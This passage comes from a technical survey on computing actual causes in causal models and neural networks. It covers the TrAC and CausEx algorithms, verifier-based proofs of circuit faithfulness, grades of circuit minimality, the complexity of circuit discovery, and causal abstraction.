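The list contains no false causes because the backward pass is exact. It keeps a combination of values only if the equations we have not cut would produce it along with the opposite outcome. So when a split passes, there is a real run of the model in which the cause has changed, the contingency has its actual values and the output event does not occur, which is what AC2 requires. Step 4 then enforces AC3.

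TrAC doesn't miss any actual cause. Each actual cause has a contingency that works for it, and we can remove variables from that contingency until every remaining one is needed. If some member of the combined set of cause and contingency could reach the output only through other members, its value couldn't affect the output, because we have fixed those other members by intervention. We could then leave it out. But every variable left in the contingency is needed, and AC3 rules out unneeded members of the cause. So every member has a path to the output that avoids the other members, and TrAC therefore tests the set. Step 4 can't remove the cause afterwards, because no smaller part of it passes.

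Woydt and colleagues' claim that TrAC is the first sound and complete algorithm for listing all actual causes is doubtful, because exhaustive search is sound and complete for any finite model. In *Searching for Actual Causes*, Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025) prove both properties for the exact form of a method that also works back from the output, one layer of direct causes at a time.

### How far TrAC scales

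A set of s variables allows 2ˢ − 1 splits with at least one variable in the cause. If the output has a ancestors, adding these up over all subsets of them gives slightly fewer than 3ᵃ tests, so in the worst case TrAC needs about as many tests as an exhaustive search of yes-or-no variables. In a model with 15 variables, the output has at most 14 ancestors, so TrAC needs up to 4.8 million tests.

Woydt and colleagues ran TrAC on 390 random models with 3 to 15 yes-or-no variables, joined by AND and OR gates with some inputs reversed, and it finished every one on a single processor core. At 15 variables, the average time ranged from 0.3 seconds for the sparsest models to 773 seconds for the densest, and the slowest model took about 1,600 seconds. One shortcut lets TrAC skip a set without splitting it if the list contains no combination that fits the actual context. In models with ten or more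 variables, the shortcuts together eliminated 73% to 94% of the candidate sets in the sparsest models and more than 97% in the others.

TrAC ran out of memory at 16 variables on a machine with 32 GB. The list of combinations can be almost as long as the list of everything the model could do, which doubles with each yes-or-no variable, so doubling the memory would allow only about one more variable.

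Woydt and colleagues also describe a version that needs less computation. It records the allowed values of each variable separately, so it loses information about which combinations are allowed. For example, if an output is 1 only when two inputs differ, each input may be 0 or 1, so the separate records would wrongly allow both to be 0. This version can safely rule out a candidate, but confirming one takes another run.

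### A network with dependent inputs

TrAC treats every variable alike, so tracing a network's output with it would require an equation and a place in the list for every unit. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, August 2026) presents an algorithm, CausEx, that instead treats the trained network as one function from the inputs to the output. CausEx combines this function with a small causal model of the inputs. The inputs can then influence each other, whereas most tests of input features assume that each can change by itself.

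Their example is a bank that uses a network to estimate the risk that a loan applicant will default. It has five yes-or-no features:

| Feature | Usual rule | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| High income | – | yes |
| Guarantor | – | no |
| High expenses | Yes if income is high | yes |
| Negative cashflow | Yes if expenses are high and income is not | yes (rule reversed) |
| Unsecured exposure | Yes if cashflow is negative and there is no guarantor | no (rule reversed) |

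The rules don't hold for everyone, so each has a background factor that can reverse it for a particular applicant. Two rules are reversed for this applicant. The network gives the applicant a score of 0.66, which is above the high-risk threshold of 0.5. The output event is a score of at least 0.5.

If we remove the high expenses, the other features stay as they are, and the score falls to 0.41. High expenses are therefore a but-for cause of the high-risk label.

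The rule for unsecured exposure is reversed for this applicant, so removing the negative cashflow makes the exposure appear, and the score stays above 0.5. If we hold the exposure at its actual value of "no", the score falls below 0.5. Negative cashflow is therefore an actual cause, with the absence of unsecured exposure as its contingency. Like Suzy's throw, it contributes to the outcome while keeping a backup from acting.

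This account of the loan is odd, and it depends entirely on the reversed rule. Modelling the exceptions differently might leave no backup, and negative cashflow would then be a but-for cause.

The list has no other entries, because changing the income, the exposure or the guarantor never brings the score below 0.5, whatever we hold fixed, and every larger set that does contains one of the two causes. Replacing the high income with a lower one also removes the high expenses, but the applicant remains at high risk, presumably because a low income itself raises the score.

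### Bounds in place of single runs

For each candidate cause, every other feature can either follow its rule or stay at its actual value. With four other features, there are 16 possible contingencies. CausEx leaves these choices open at first and calculates the lowest and highest scores that any of them could produce.

CausEx does this with interval arithmetic, giving each undecided feature a range that covers both options. It passes these ranges through the rules, using formulas such as a × b for "a and b", and then through the network. For example, if a and b both lie between 0 and 1, then 2a − b lies between −1 and 2, and after a ReLU the range is 0 to 2.

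The final range for the score leads to one of three actions:

- If the whole range is at or above 0.5, no contingency can help, and CausEx discards them all at once.
- If the whole range is below 0.5, every contingency works, and CausEx records the smallest.
- If the range includes scores on both sides of 0.5, CausEx picks an undecided feature and splits the problem in two. In one half the feature follows its rule, and in the other it stays at its actual value.

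Mathematicians call this "branch and bound". For the applicant's high income, the first range, 0.08 to 1.00, is inconclusive, so CausEx splits on cashflow and then on expenses. All four resulting ranges lie above 0.5, so seven calculations rule out all 16 contingencies. For negative cashflow, one split on unsecured exposure is enough. CausEx discards the half where the exposure follows its rule and confirms the half where it stays at "no".

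The ranges are often wider than necessary. For example, interval arithmetic puts a − a between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. A range that is too wide can cause unnecessary splits but never a wrong answer, and once every feature has a role, the range shrinks to a single score. CausEx tests small sets before large ones and skips any set that contains a known cause, so every cause it returns is minimal. The proof assumes exact arithmetic. The software rechecks each cause at high precision but can't exclude very small rounding errors.

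In the worst case, CausEx is slower than exhaustive search, because it may have to split the ranges down to single values, and evaluating a range takes longer than a single run. It saves time only if most ranges can be decided early. Splitting on the feature with the widest range worked much better than any of the six alternatives Strobel and colleagues tried.

### Results on random models

Strobel and colleagues tested CausEx on random causal models, each with a network trained on its features. The output event was the output staying within 0.3 of its actual value. They ran nine cases for each number of features and allowed 180 seconds per case.

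| Features | CausEx, median time | Exhaustive search, median time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 s | 4.2 s |
| 20 | 5.8 s | 92.0 s |
| 28 | 34.5 s | no case finished |
| 30 | 122.3 s (a third of cases unfinished) | no case finished |
| 34 | no case finished | no case finished |

CausEx finished every case with up to 28 features, where there are up to 2.3 × 10¹³ ways to choose a cause and a contingency. Whenever exhaustive search also finished, it found the same causes as CausEx.

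Of the 115 cases that CausEx completed, 68.7% had several causes, 13.0% had exactly one, and 18.3% had none. We can give the network any possible input by changing some features and holding the others fixed, so if a case has no cause, no possible input would have moved the output by more than 0.3.

Most of the lists would be hard for a person to use. The 115 cases had 10,885 causes, and only 52 of them were single features. A search that stopped at sets of eight features would have missed about 40% of the causes. An analyst who tests one feature at a time would find almost none of the causes in these models. However, the random gates and networks may produce more large joint causes than real data would.

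### Treating dependent inputs as independent

Strobel and colleagues also ran CausEx with all the links between features removed. It then returned 59% more causes, which were 20% larger on average, and found only a third of the true ones. Compared with the full model, the 15,776 causes found this way fell into three groups:

| Status under the full model | Share |
|---|---|
| Also a minimal cause | 20.7% |
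| Removes the output event, but contains a smaller cause | 74.3% |
| Spurious | 5.0% |

The sets are too large because the model without links omits the effects of one feature on another. In a second loan example, changing the applicant's income is enough to change the label, because it also changes the expenses. Without the links, no single feature is enough, and the closest match is income and expenses together.

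They then applied CausEx to the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, the largest food-assistance programme in the United States. They trained a network to predict which households' benefit decisions a reviewer would find wrong. The network used 20 features, ten of which follow from the others under federal regulations. For example, the feature "has an elderly or disabled member" is true if either of two other features is true. The test data contained 11 distinct household profiles that the network flagged for review.

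CausEx listed every cause for all 11 in a median of 4.6 seconds, compared with 43.2 seconds for exhaustive search. The median number of causes was 23 with the links and 50 without them. Of the 1,118 causes found without the links, 14.8% matched a cause in the full model, and Strobel and colleagues classed 14.9% as spurious.

They called a cause spurious if changing it no longer removed the flag once they had recalculated the dependent features. This is the but-for test with no contingency, and the applicant's negative cashflow would fail it too. Under the modified definition, none of these causes can be wholly spurious. If changing a set of features removes the flag while all the others keep their actual values, the full model allows the same change with the other features as the contingency, so the set must be an actual cause or contain one. Ignoring the links can still produce oversized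 sets and miss causes.

Holding features fixed can also produce households that couldn't exist. For example, we can remove a household's only elderly member while holding "has an elderly or disabled member" at "yes", even though nobody in the household is disabled. Halpern discounted this kind of abnormal world in the railway example. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that CausEx can identify a derived feature such as "eligible" as a cause, although no caseworker could change it directly.

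The network predicted poorly: its accuracy was 62.8%, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 60.3%. The causes explain why the network flagged a household, but they don't explain why a reviewer would find a mistake.

### Faster searches that find less

Finding a single cause takes much less work. *From Checking to Inference* (Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020) translates the definition into optimisation problems for standard solvers. On yes-or-no models with more than 8,000 variables, a solver can check a proposed cause in seconds and find one in minutes. It returns one cause of the smallest possible size, but not the others. The approach scales poorly with the size of a neural network because the solver needs constraints for every unit. Strobel and colleagues used it to look for all the causes in their random models. It finished no case with ten or more features on networks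 of 480 hidden units, but it could handle ten features on networks of 96 units. It also finished 8 of the 11 food-assistance profiles.

Reyd and colleagues try to list every cause but accept that they may miss some. Their basic method, a beam search, tries changing each variable alone, keeps a fixed number of the most promising trials, changes or holds fixed one more variable in each, and repeats. The number of trials grows only polynomially with the number of variables. The method also works on systems with unknown equations, as long as researchers can intervene on them and observe the result.

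However, researchers must design a score for how close each trial came to removing the output event, and the search misses any cause whose early steps score badly. Joint causes seem especially likely to be missed. In the "or" forest, removing the lightning alone brings the forest no closer to surviving, so that trial scores poorly and the search may drop it before also removing the match.

The speed advantage depends on which causes we ask for. In models with 18 features, this search found the single-feature causes in about 0.05 seconds, while CausEx took 5.3 seconds. When Strobel and colleagues asked for causes of every size, the search timed out on most cases with 14 features and on 10 of the 11 food-assistance profiles.

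A missing cause matters most when people use the list to compare responsibility. On one measure, an event's responsibility is 1 divided by the number of variables in the smallest combination of cause and contingency that includes the event in the cause. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, six votes must change to reverse the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each winning voter's responsibility is 1. A search that misses the smallest combination will understate an event's responsibility.

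### From inputs to internal components

Network size hardly affected CausEx's running time. With ten input features, the median stayed between 3.8 and 4.4 seconds as Strobel and colleagues increased the network from 96 hidden units to 8,160. This is because CausEx assigns roles only to the inputs, so a larger network slows each calculation but adds no new candidates for the cause or the contingency.

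This was also an easy test. Models with only six features took 3.6 seconds, so startup probably took most of the time, and network size didn't affect exhaustive search either. Network size might matter more with 28 features, where CausEx has many more ranges to calculate.

The price of this approach is that CausEx can't show what happened between the input and the output. For that, the internal components would need roles of their own. If we can change each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, hold it at its actual output or let it recompute, the number of possible trials is

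3¹⁴⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁶⁸

At a billion per second, the trials would take about 10⁵² years. This count excludes the MLP layers and uses a single variable per head for the whole prompt. With a separate variable for each head at each of the 14 words and punctuation marks in the prompt about Mary and John, the number of trials has 962 digits.

These are worst cases, and good shortcuts can avoid most of the trials. With causes limited to eight features, CausEx finished one of nine cases with 56 features, where there are about 5.8 × 10²³ combinations, but it ran out of time on the other eight. With 144 heads, there would be far more combinations. TrAC's list could have up to 2¹⁴⁴ entries (about 2 × 10⁴³) even if each head had only two possible outputs.

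The most obvious way to divide the problem also fails for transformers. The exact method of Reyd and colleagues searches only a variable's direct causes at each step, so it saves work when each variable has few of them. In GPT-2 small, all 144 heads write to the residual stream, so they are all direct causes of the output, and the first step alone has 2¹⁴⁴ combinations to search.

A head's outputs are also continuous rather than yes-or-no values. Strobel and colleagues point out that with continuous variables, listing all the causes is no longer a finite search, and researchers must first decide which changes to allow. Researchers could allow each head only one replacement output, such as its average, but the list would then be complete only for that replacement. Proofs about internal components have therefore been narrower, showing, for example, that a given circuit behaves correctly over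 a range of inputs.

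## Proving a circuit correct over a range of inputs

Testing a circuit on 1,000 inputs shows how it behaves on those inputs, while a proof can show that it agrees with the whole network on every input in a region, including untested ones.

A circuit may need more parts to be correct on every possible input than on a set of test inputs. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) studied a digit classifier that divides each image into 16 blocks and gives each block one of four values. On 510 distinct test images, 11 of the blocks were enough to determine every prediction. Over all 4¹⁶ possible images (about 4.3 billion), 15 blocks were needed. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas found two images that differ only in that block but get different predictions.

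The classifier is a decision tree, so Simas didn't have to run it on all 4.3 billion images. Each branch ends in a single prediction and covers a simple box of block values, so comparing the boxes is enough. Most of the 4.3 billion images probably look nothing like a digit, though, so some of the extra blocks may matter only for images that the classifier will never receive.

### Comparing a circuit with its network

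Neural networks don't come with a short list of boxes, so a proof about one needs a verifier, a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a forbidden kind of output, and determines whether any input in the region produces that output. For networks built from ReLUs and linear steps, this can be determined exactly, but doing so is NP-hard. Modern verifiers therefore calculate bounds on the output over the whole region and split the problem when the bounds are inconclusive, as CausEx does. If a query runs out of time, the verifier returns "unknown".

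In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, to find circuits. A verifier normally takes one network, so they join the whole network to a copy in which everything outside the circuit has a fixed value, such as zero. Both receive the same input, and the verifier looks for an input on which their outputs differ by more than a tolerance δ.

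A small example shows why the two must share an input. Suppose a network computes

y = x + ReLU(x − 1)

for x between 0 and 1.5, and a proposed circuit leaves out the ReLU and just outputs x. Tests at x = 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 show perfect agreement. Over the whole region, the network's output lies between 0 and 2 and the circuit's between 0 and 1.5. From those ranges alone, the network's output minus the circuit's could be anything from −1.5 to 2. But when both receive the same x, the difference is exactly ReLU(x − 1), which lies between 0 and 0.5. The circuit therefore passes if δ is 0.5 and fails if δ is 0.4.

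### Robustness to inputs and to replacement values

Write f_G(z) for the network's output on an input z. Write f_C(z | α) for the output of circuit C on z when the parts outside it have the values α. Hadad and colleagues define two properties:

- **Input robustness:** α stays fixed, and |f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in the region.
- **Patching robustness:** the input x stays fixed, and |f_C(x | α) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ for every α that some input in the region produces.

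The second property requires the circuit to tolerate a whole range of replacements, which avoids the choice between zeros, means and resampled values. All the values in α come from the same input, so in the earlier example of two neurons on a circle, every replacement is a real point on the circle. Hadad and colleagues test this property by giving the two joined copies separate inputs. The whole network runs on z, and its activations fill in the missing parts of the circuit, which runs on x.

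In the experiments, though, z is always very close to x, so the replacement activations are close to the originals and still contain much of the same information. If the region shrank to x alone, every replacement would equal the original value, and even a circuit with no parts would pass. So a part outside a patching-robust circuit may still be necessary when its replacement comes from a very different input.

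### Results on four image networks

To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues started with the whole network, went through its parts from the last layer to the first, and dropped each part if the remaining circuit still passed a test of its output. They ran two versions of this greedy search. One tested the output on three images, usually of the same class. The other dropped a part only if the verifier proved that the output stayed within the tolerance for every image close to those three. For CIFAR-10, "close" meant that no pixel value changed by more than 0.015, which is almost invisible. Both versions set the dropped parts to zero.

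| Dataset | Parts in the network | Average circuit size (tested / proved) | Input-robust circuits (tested / proved) | Average time (tested / proved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 72 filters | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% / 100% | 0.2 s / 2,971 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 34 neurons | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% / 100% | 0.3 s / 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% / 100% | 0.1 s / 991 s |
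| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 filters | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% / 100% | 0.01 s / 180 s |

The search guarantees the 100% figures because it never drops a part without a proof. The lower figures show how easily a circuit that works on a few images can fail on almost identical ones. But those circuits were tested on only the three original images. A search that also tested some altered images would probably have done better, with far less computation than a proof, so the table exaggerates the advantage of proof over sampling in general.

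Proved circuits also get larger as the input region grows. On MNIST, circuits proved for pixel changes of up to 0.005 averaged 14.5 of 34 neurons, while those proved for changes of up to 0.05 averaged 28.8. A guarantee that covers many more images may therefore leave a circuit little simpler than the network. None of the tested circuits was robust over the larger region.

A proved circuit could still give a different answer, because the tolerance for CIFAR-10 and MNIST let the logit of the right class move by up to 2 and the test ignored the other logits. Hadad and colleagues also tried a test that required the right class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up, which is closer to the output events in earlier sections. On MNIST, 73% of the tested circuits passed, and they averaged 5.2 neurons, compared with 12.0 for the proved ones.

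For patching robustness, they compared the proved circuits with circuits found by replacing missing parts with zeros or means:

| Dataset | Robust, found with zeros | Robust, found with means | Robust, proved | Average size (zeros / means / proved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 65.1 / 64.1 / 65.6 |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 100% | 20.0 / 19.2 / 17.0 |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 100% | 32.6 / 33.4 / 34.3 |
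| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 100% | 5.8 / 5.4 / 5.4 |

These percentages leave out the cases in which the verifier ran out of time, which were 31% of the CIFAR-10 cases. The CIFAR-10 circuits also keep about 65 of 72 filters, so they explain very little. The MNIST circuits again depended on the size of the region, and the proved ones averaged 11.3 neurons when the replacements came from images within 0.005 of the original and 23.2 when the limit was 0.05.

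All four networks are tiny. The one for MNIST has 10,479 parameters, compared with about 124 million in GPT-2 small. In the other three, the search covers only the filters and leaves intact the final layers, which contain most of the weights. Hadad and colleagues did not test a language model. They say verifiers can now handle some networks with millions of parameters, but transformers remain a major challenge.

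Language also calls for a different kind of region. Changing a pixel slightly gives another image, but changing a word's activations slightly doesn't usually give another word, so a finite set of prompts is a more natural region. With 100 names, the sentence about Mary and John has 9,900 versions with two different names. A researcher could prove agreement on that set without a verifier by running the circuit and the network on every version. This wouldn't extend to free text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10⁶⁵ prompts of 14 tokens.

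### Four grades of minimality

A proof of agreement doesn't show that a circuit's parts are necessary, because the whole network always agrees with itself. We also need to know whether a smaller circuit would pass. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality with a network that has two yes-or-no inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

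The symbol ⊕ means XOR, and the output is the XOR of all six nodes. Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is x₂. A circuit passes if it also outputs x₂ on all four possible inputs when the nodes outside it are set to 0.

| Grade | Requirement | Example | What could still go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its parts breaks it | All six nodes (removing v₁ breaks it) | v₆ |
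| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} | v₂ and v₃ together |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of its parts breaks it | {v₂, v₄} | Nothing, though {v₁} is smaller |
| Cardinally minimal | No passing circuit has fewer parts | {v₁} | Nothing |

The locally minimal circuit, {v₁, v₂, v₃}, computes x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁. Removing either v₂ or v₃ leaves x₂ ⊕ x₁, which is wrong whenever x₁ is 1. Each is therefore necessary to the circuit, but removing both leaves v₁, which gives the right output, the reverse of what happens in overdetermination.

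The example also shows that a small circuit can leave out a cause of the output. When both inputs are 1, v₂ and the network's output are both 1. Setting v₂ to 0 changes the output to 0, so v₂ is a but-for cause of the output in the whole network, but the smallest circuit contains only v₁.

### When greedy removal works

On this network, greedy removal can drop v₆, but dropping any other single node breaks the circuit. It therefore ends with five nodes whatever order it follows, although one would be enough. This five-node circuit is locally minimal, since removing any single node breaks it, though Hadad and colleagues offer it as an example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal.

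A single greedy pass needs one check per part. Repeating the pass until no more parts can be removed guarantees a locally minimal circuit, but the number of checks can grow with the square of the number of parts. Finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes far fewer checks. We can put the parts in order and remove the first half, then remove more if the rest still passes and fewer if it doesn't. The search ends where the circuit passes but removing the next part makes it fail. With 72 filters, this takes at most seven checks.

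Greedy removal does better if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a passing circuit never makes it fail. The XOR test isn't monotonic, because {v₁} passes and {v₁, v₂} fails. The image test in which a few pixels gave "ladybug" and adding a few more gave "eft" isn't monotonic either.

With a monotonic test, one greedy pass always ends in a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the search ended in C, but a smaller circuit C′ inside C also passed the test. Then some part p is in C but not in C′. When the search tested removing p, the remaining circuit still contained all of C′, so by monotonicity it would have passed and the search would have dropped p, which contradicts p being in C.

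Hadad and colleagues prove that a test is monotonic under three conditions. The test must require both kinds of robustness at once. The region that supplies replacement values must include the region of inputs. The activations must be "closed under concatenation", meaning that if we take some parts' activations from one input and other parts' from another, some input in the region produces that exact mixture. The researchers reason that a passing circuit already tolerates every allowed value of a missing part, including the part's normal value, so restoring the part cannot make the circuit fail the test.

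The last condition is very demanding. The two neurons on a circle fail it, because combining their values from different inputs can give a point off the circle. In a network of plain layers, the first layer's activations determine the second's, so we can't freely combine the first layer from one input with the second layer from another. If every neuron counts as a part, the condition holds only when the second layer doesn't vary over the region. Hadad and colleagues don't report checking the condition, and it almost certainly fails for their MNIST network.

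### Blocking sets and a lower bound

Even a subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest, as {v₂, v₄} shows. Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets to find out how small a circuit could be. A blocking set is a group of parts of which every passing circuit must include at least one. Similarly, every sufficient reason must share at least one input with every contrastive set.

If the test is monotonic, a set is blocking exactly when removing it from the whole network makes the network fail the test. We can therefore find blocking sets by removing single parts, then pairs, then triples. The smallest set that shares a member with every blocking set found so far can't be larger than the smallest passing circuit, so its size is a lower bound on the size of that circuit. If this set also passes the test, it is a smallest passing circuit.

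Take the network y = A ∧ (B ∨ C), with all three parts at 1 and missing parts set to 0. Removing one part at a time gives one blocking set, {A}, so a circuit needs at least one part. But {A} is not a circuit, because the output is 0 when B and C are both missing. Removing pairs then gives another blocking set, {B, C}. The smallest sets that share a member with both blocking sets are {A, B} and {A, C}. Each keeps the output at 1, so the smallest circuits have two parts.

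The same method gives a wrong answer for the XOR network, which has no monotonic test. Removing any one of the first five nodes breaks the network, so each counts as a blocking set, and the method implies that a circuit needs at least five nodes when the true minimum is one.

Hadad and colleagues tried the method on 50 MNIST images with blocking sets of up to three neurons, running thousands of verifier queries per image in parallel. They left out one image for which the search had removed every neuron and the empty circuit still passed. No circuit from the greedy search was smaller than the calculated bound, and some matched it. If the test were monotonic, the matches would prove that those circuits were as small as possible. Without monotonicity, a match isn't proof, because in the XOR network the greedy search and the bound agree on five nodes and are both wrong.

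### How hard is it to find circuits?

Faster verifiers would help with larger networks, but finding a small circuit is also hard when each check takes only one run. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, work out the worst-case difficulty of many questions about circuits. They study multi-layer perceptrons, networks of plain layers like the MLP layers in a transformer. These are some of their results for circuits of neurons, with removed neurons set to zero:

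| Question | For one input | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most k neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some k or fewer neurons include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k or fewer neurons from a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
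| How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Can we find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit? | Yes, in polynomial time | Open |

Here a circuit is sufficient if it gives the network's output by itself. A problem is in coNP if a single counterexample can show that the answer is "no", and #P is the corresponding class of problems that count solutions.

The first row shows how much harder the problem becomes when a proof must cover all inputs instead of one. For one input, researchers can check a proposed circuit with a single run, so they could translate the search for a circuit into a logic problem and use standard solvers. Over all inputs, even checking a circuit requires searching for an input on which it fails. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a dataset can fail elsewhere.

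The second and third rows give two meanings of "necessary". In the XOR network, removing v₂ changes the output, so {v₂} passes the test in the second row. It fails the stricter test in the third row, because {v₁} is sufficient without v₂. The smallest sets that meet the stricter test, such as {v₁, v₂, v₃}, have three nodes. A set that meets this test is a blocking set, which Adolfi and colleagues call a necessary circuit.

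Approximation doesn't remove the difficulty. For sufficient circuits, necessary circuits and removal sets, Adolfi and colleagues rule out fast methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest size. They also rule out three kinds of algorithm that may sometimes fail or run slowly, and schemes that get as close as we like to the smallest size given more computing time. But ruling out those schemes doesn't by itself exclude a fast method that always finds, say, a circuit at most twice the smallest size.

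Making the network shallow doesn't help in general either. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if its running time grows explosively only with one quantity, so it is manageable when that quantity is small. Adolfi and colleagues show that finding a small sufficient circuit is W[1]-hard, and so probably not fixed-parameter tractable, even when they treat the network's depth, its number of inputs and outputs, its largest weight and the circuit's size as such quantities.

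The question in the fourth row, about surviving removals, is an exception because it becomes tractable when the given group is small enough for us to try every subset. The three name movers and eight backups in GPT-2 small have 2,048 subsets, so we can easily test them all on a prompt. It is harder to know which heads to put in the group.

Finding a quasi-minimal circuit is also tractable, as the halving search suggests, and Adolfi and colleagues give a version for patching. They argue that common search methods often return something like a quasi-minimal circuit, with at least one part that matters and an unknown number of parts that don't.

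### What the hardness results assume

The NP-hardness results rule out fast methods only if P ≠ NP. The W[1] results assume that FPT ≠ W[1], where FPT is the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems.

A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was disproved in October 2026. It held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a disproof by one of their AI models. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the proof checker Lean verified OpenAI's proof with a slightly weaker time bound that still refutes the hypothesis. The new algorithm is faster than exponential but not polynomial, so P versus NP remains open.

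The results that need only P ≠ NP are therefore unaffected. The W[1] results lost some indirect support, because the hypothesis implied that FPT and W[1] are different. Its refutation removes that reason for believing they differ, but does not show that they are equal.

Papernotes' *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* summarises a proof that several verification problems for two-layer ReLU networks are W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. It then uses the hypothesis to conclude that the problems are not fixed-parameter tractable. The W[1]-hardness still holds, but the conclusion now requires assuming FPT ≠ W[1] instead.

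The new algorithm doesn't necessarily make circuits easier to find. To use it, we would have to translate the network into a 3-SAT problem, which may need variables for every weight, not just every neuron. A network with 1,000 neurons can have hundreds of thousands of weights, so an algorithm that is subexponential in the number of weights may still be slower than trying every set of neurons.

### Do trained networks behave like the worst case?

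Hardness proofs concern the hardest networks to analyse that anyone could construct, such as networks that encode logic puzzles. Training may produce networks that are much easier to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but say the evidence so far is against it, because existing search methods often find circuits that are unfaithful, larger than necessary or very different from one run to the next.

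That evidence is weak, because a poor search method can fail on an easy problem. Solvers can also often handle large cases of some NP-complete problems, including logic and hitting-set problems. Simas proves that checking whether one input is unnecessary can be coNP-complete when the system is a compact Boolean circuit, but the digit classifier's tree structure made the same kind of check feasible over 4.3 billion images. Hadad and colleagues completed most of their proofs, though only on very small networks.

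If a network contains many small sufficient circuits, as the experiments on GPT-2 small suggest, a simple search has a good chance of finding one, but having so many makes it harder to find them all.

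## Deciding whether a trace matches how the network computes

Even if researchers had unlimited computing power, an exact list of causes would describe only the variables they chose. The list can be sound and complete for those variables even if the network computes with different ones.

### Concepts spread over many neurons

Suppose ten neurons each have a value of 1 when the subject of a sentence is plural and −1 when it is singular. The network writes "are" if their average is above 0 and "is" otherwise. With a plural subject, interventions give these results:

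| Intervention | Average | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | are |
| Set one neuron to 0 | 0.9 | are |
| Set one neuron to −1 | 0.8 | are |
| Set five neurons to −1 | 0 | is |
| Remove the shared direction | 0 | is |

The shared direction is the pattern in which all ten neurons have the same value, and removing it means subtracting the neurons' average value from each one. The direction is necessary for the output "are", but no single neuron is. If each neuron can only be 1 or −1, any five of them form a joint cause, so a complete list of actual causes has 252 entries. The list has only one entry if the direction is the variable instead. Both lists are correct, but the longer one doesn't show that the network uses a single piece of information.

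Removing all ten neurons would be a poor substitute for removing the direction, because the same neurons can also carry other information. Suppose past tense adds 1 to the first five neurons and subtracts 1 from the other five. The average stays the same, so the verb's grammatical number doesn't change. Setting all ten neurons to zero would erase both number and tense, while removing the shared direction would erase only number.

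The language model built from logical units shows a similar contrast. Removing a single unit hardly changed its predictions, but *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* also tested whole directions, and removing these had a large effect. One unit separates common tokens, such as "the" and commas, from content words. Removing the direction for this distinction from the first layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. For a unit that responds to sentence boundaries, the figure was 228.

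These ratios may exaggerate the importance of the directions. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random direction usually captures little of the variation. The control used random directions of the same length, but apparently didn't match how much each removal changed the activation. The model also has only 125 million parameters and an unusual design.

Sparse features are already directions, but they can have the same problem. *From Correlation to Cause* removed fifteen name features from GPT-2 small, and nearly all the answers stayed right. The average logit difference fell only from 3.71 to 3.33. Those fifteen features accounted for 31% of the variation in the activation, compared with 99.7% for the full dictionary of 1,024, so much of the variation remained and could have carried the answer.

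What a feature responds to also predicted its effect poorly. Of the ten features tested individually, the two that responded most selectively to their name as the answer had the smallest effects when removed. On reworded prompts, the features still responded strongly, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Another approach is to start with a simple algorithm and check whether the network responds to interventions in the same way. If it does, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. It presents two pairs of objects and asks whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. An algorithm for this has three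 steps:

- B₁: do the first two objects match?
- B₂: do the last two objects match?
- C: do B₁ and B₂ have the same answer?

Here is a simplified version of their network, with each object coded as 0 or 1:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)
- y = |(h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)|

The network's answer is "yes" if y is 0. The first pair matches exactly when neurons h₁ and h₂ are both 0, so together they correspond to B₁. Likewise, h₃ and h₄ together correspond to B₂.

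An interchange intervention tests this by patching the network and making the corresponding change in the algorithm. On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), only the second pair matches, so the answer is "no". If we copy h₁ and h₂ from an input whose first pair matches, both become 0 and the network outputs "yes". Setting B₁ to "match" in the algorithm also gives "yes".

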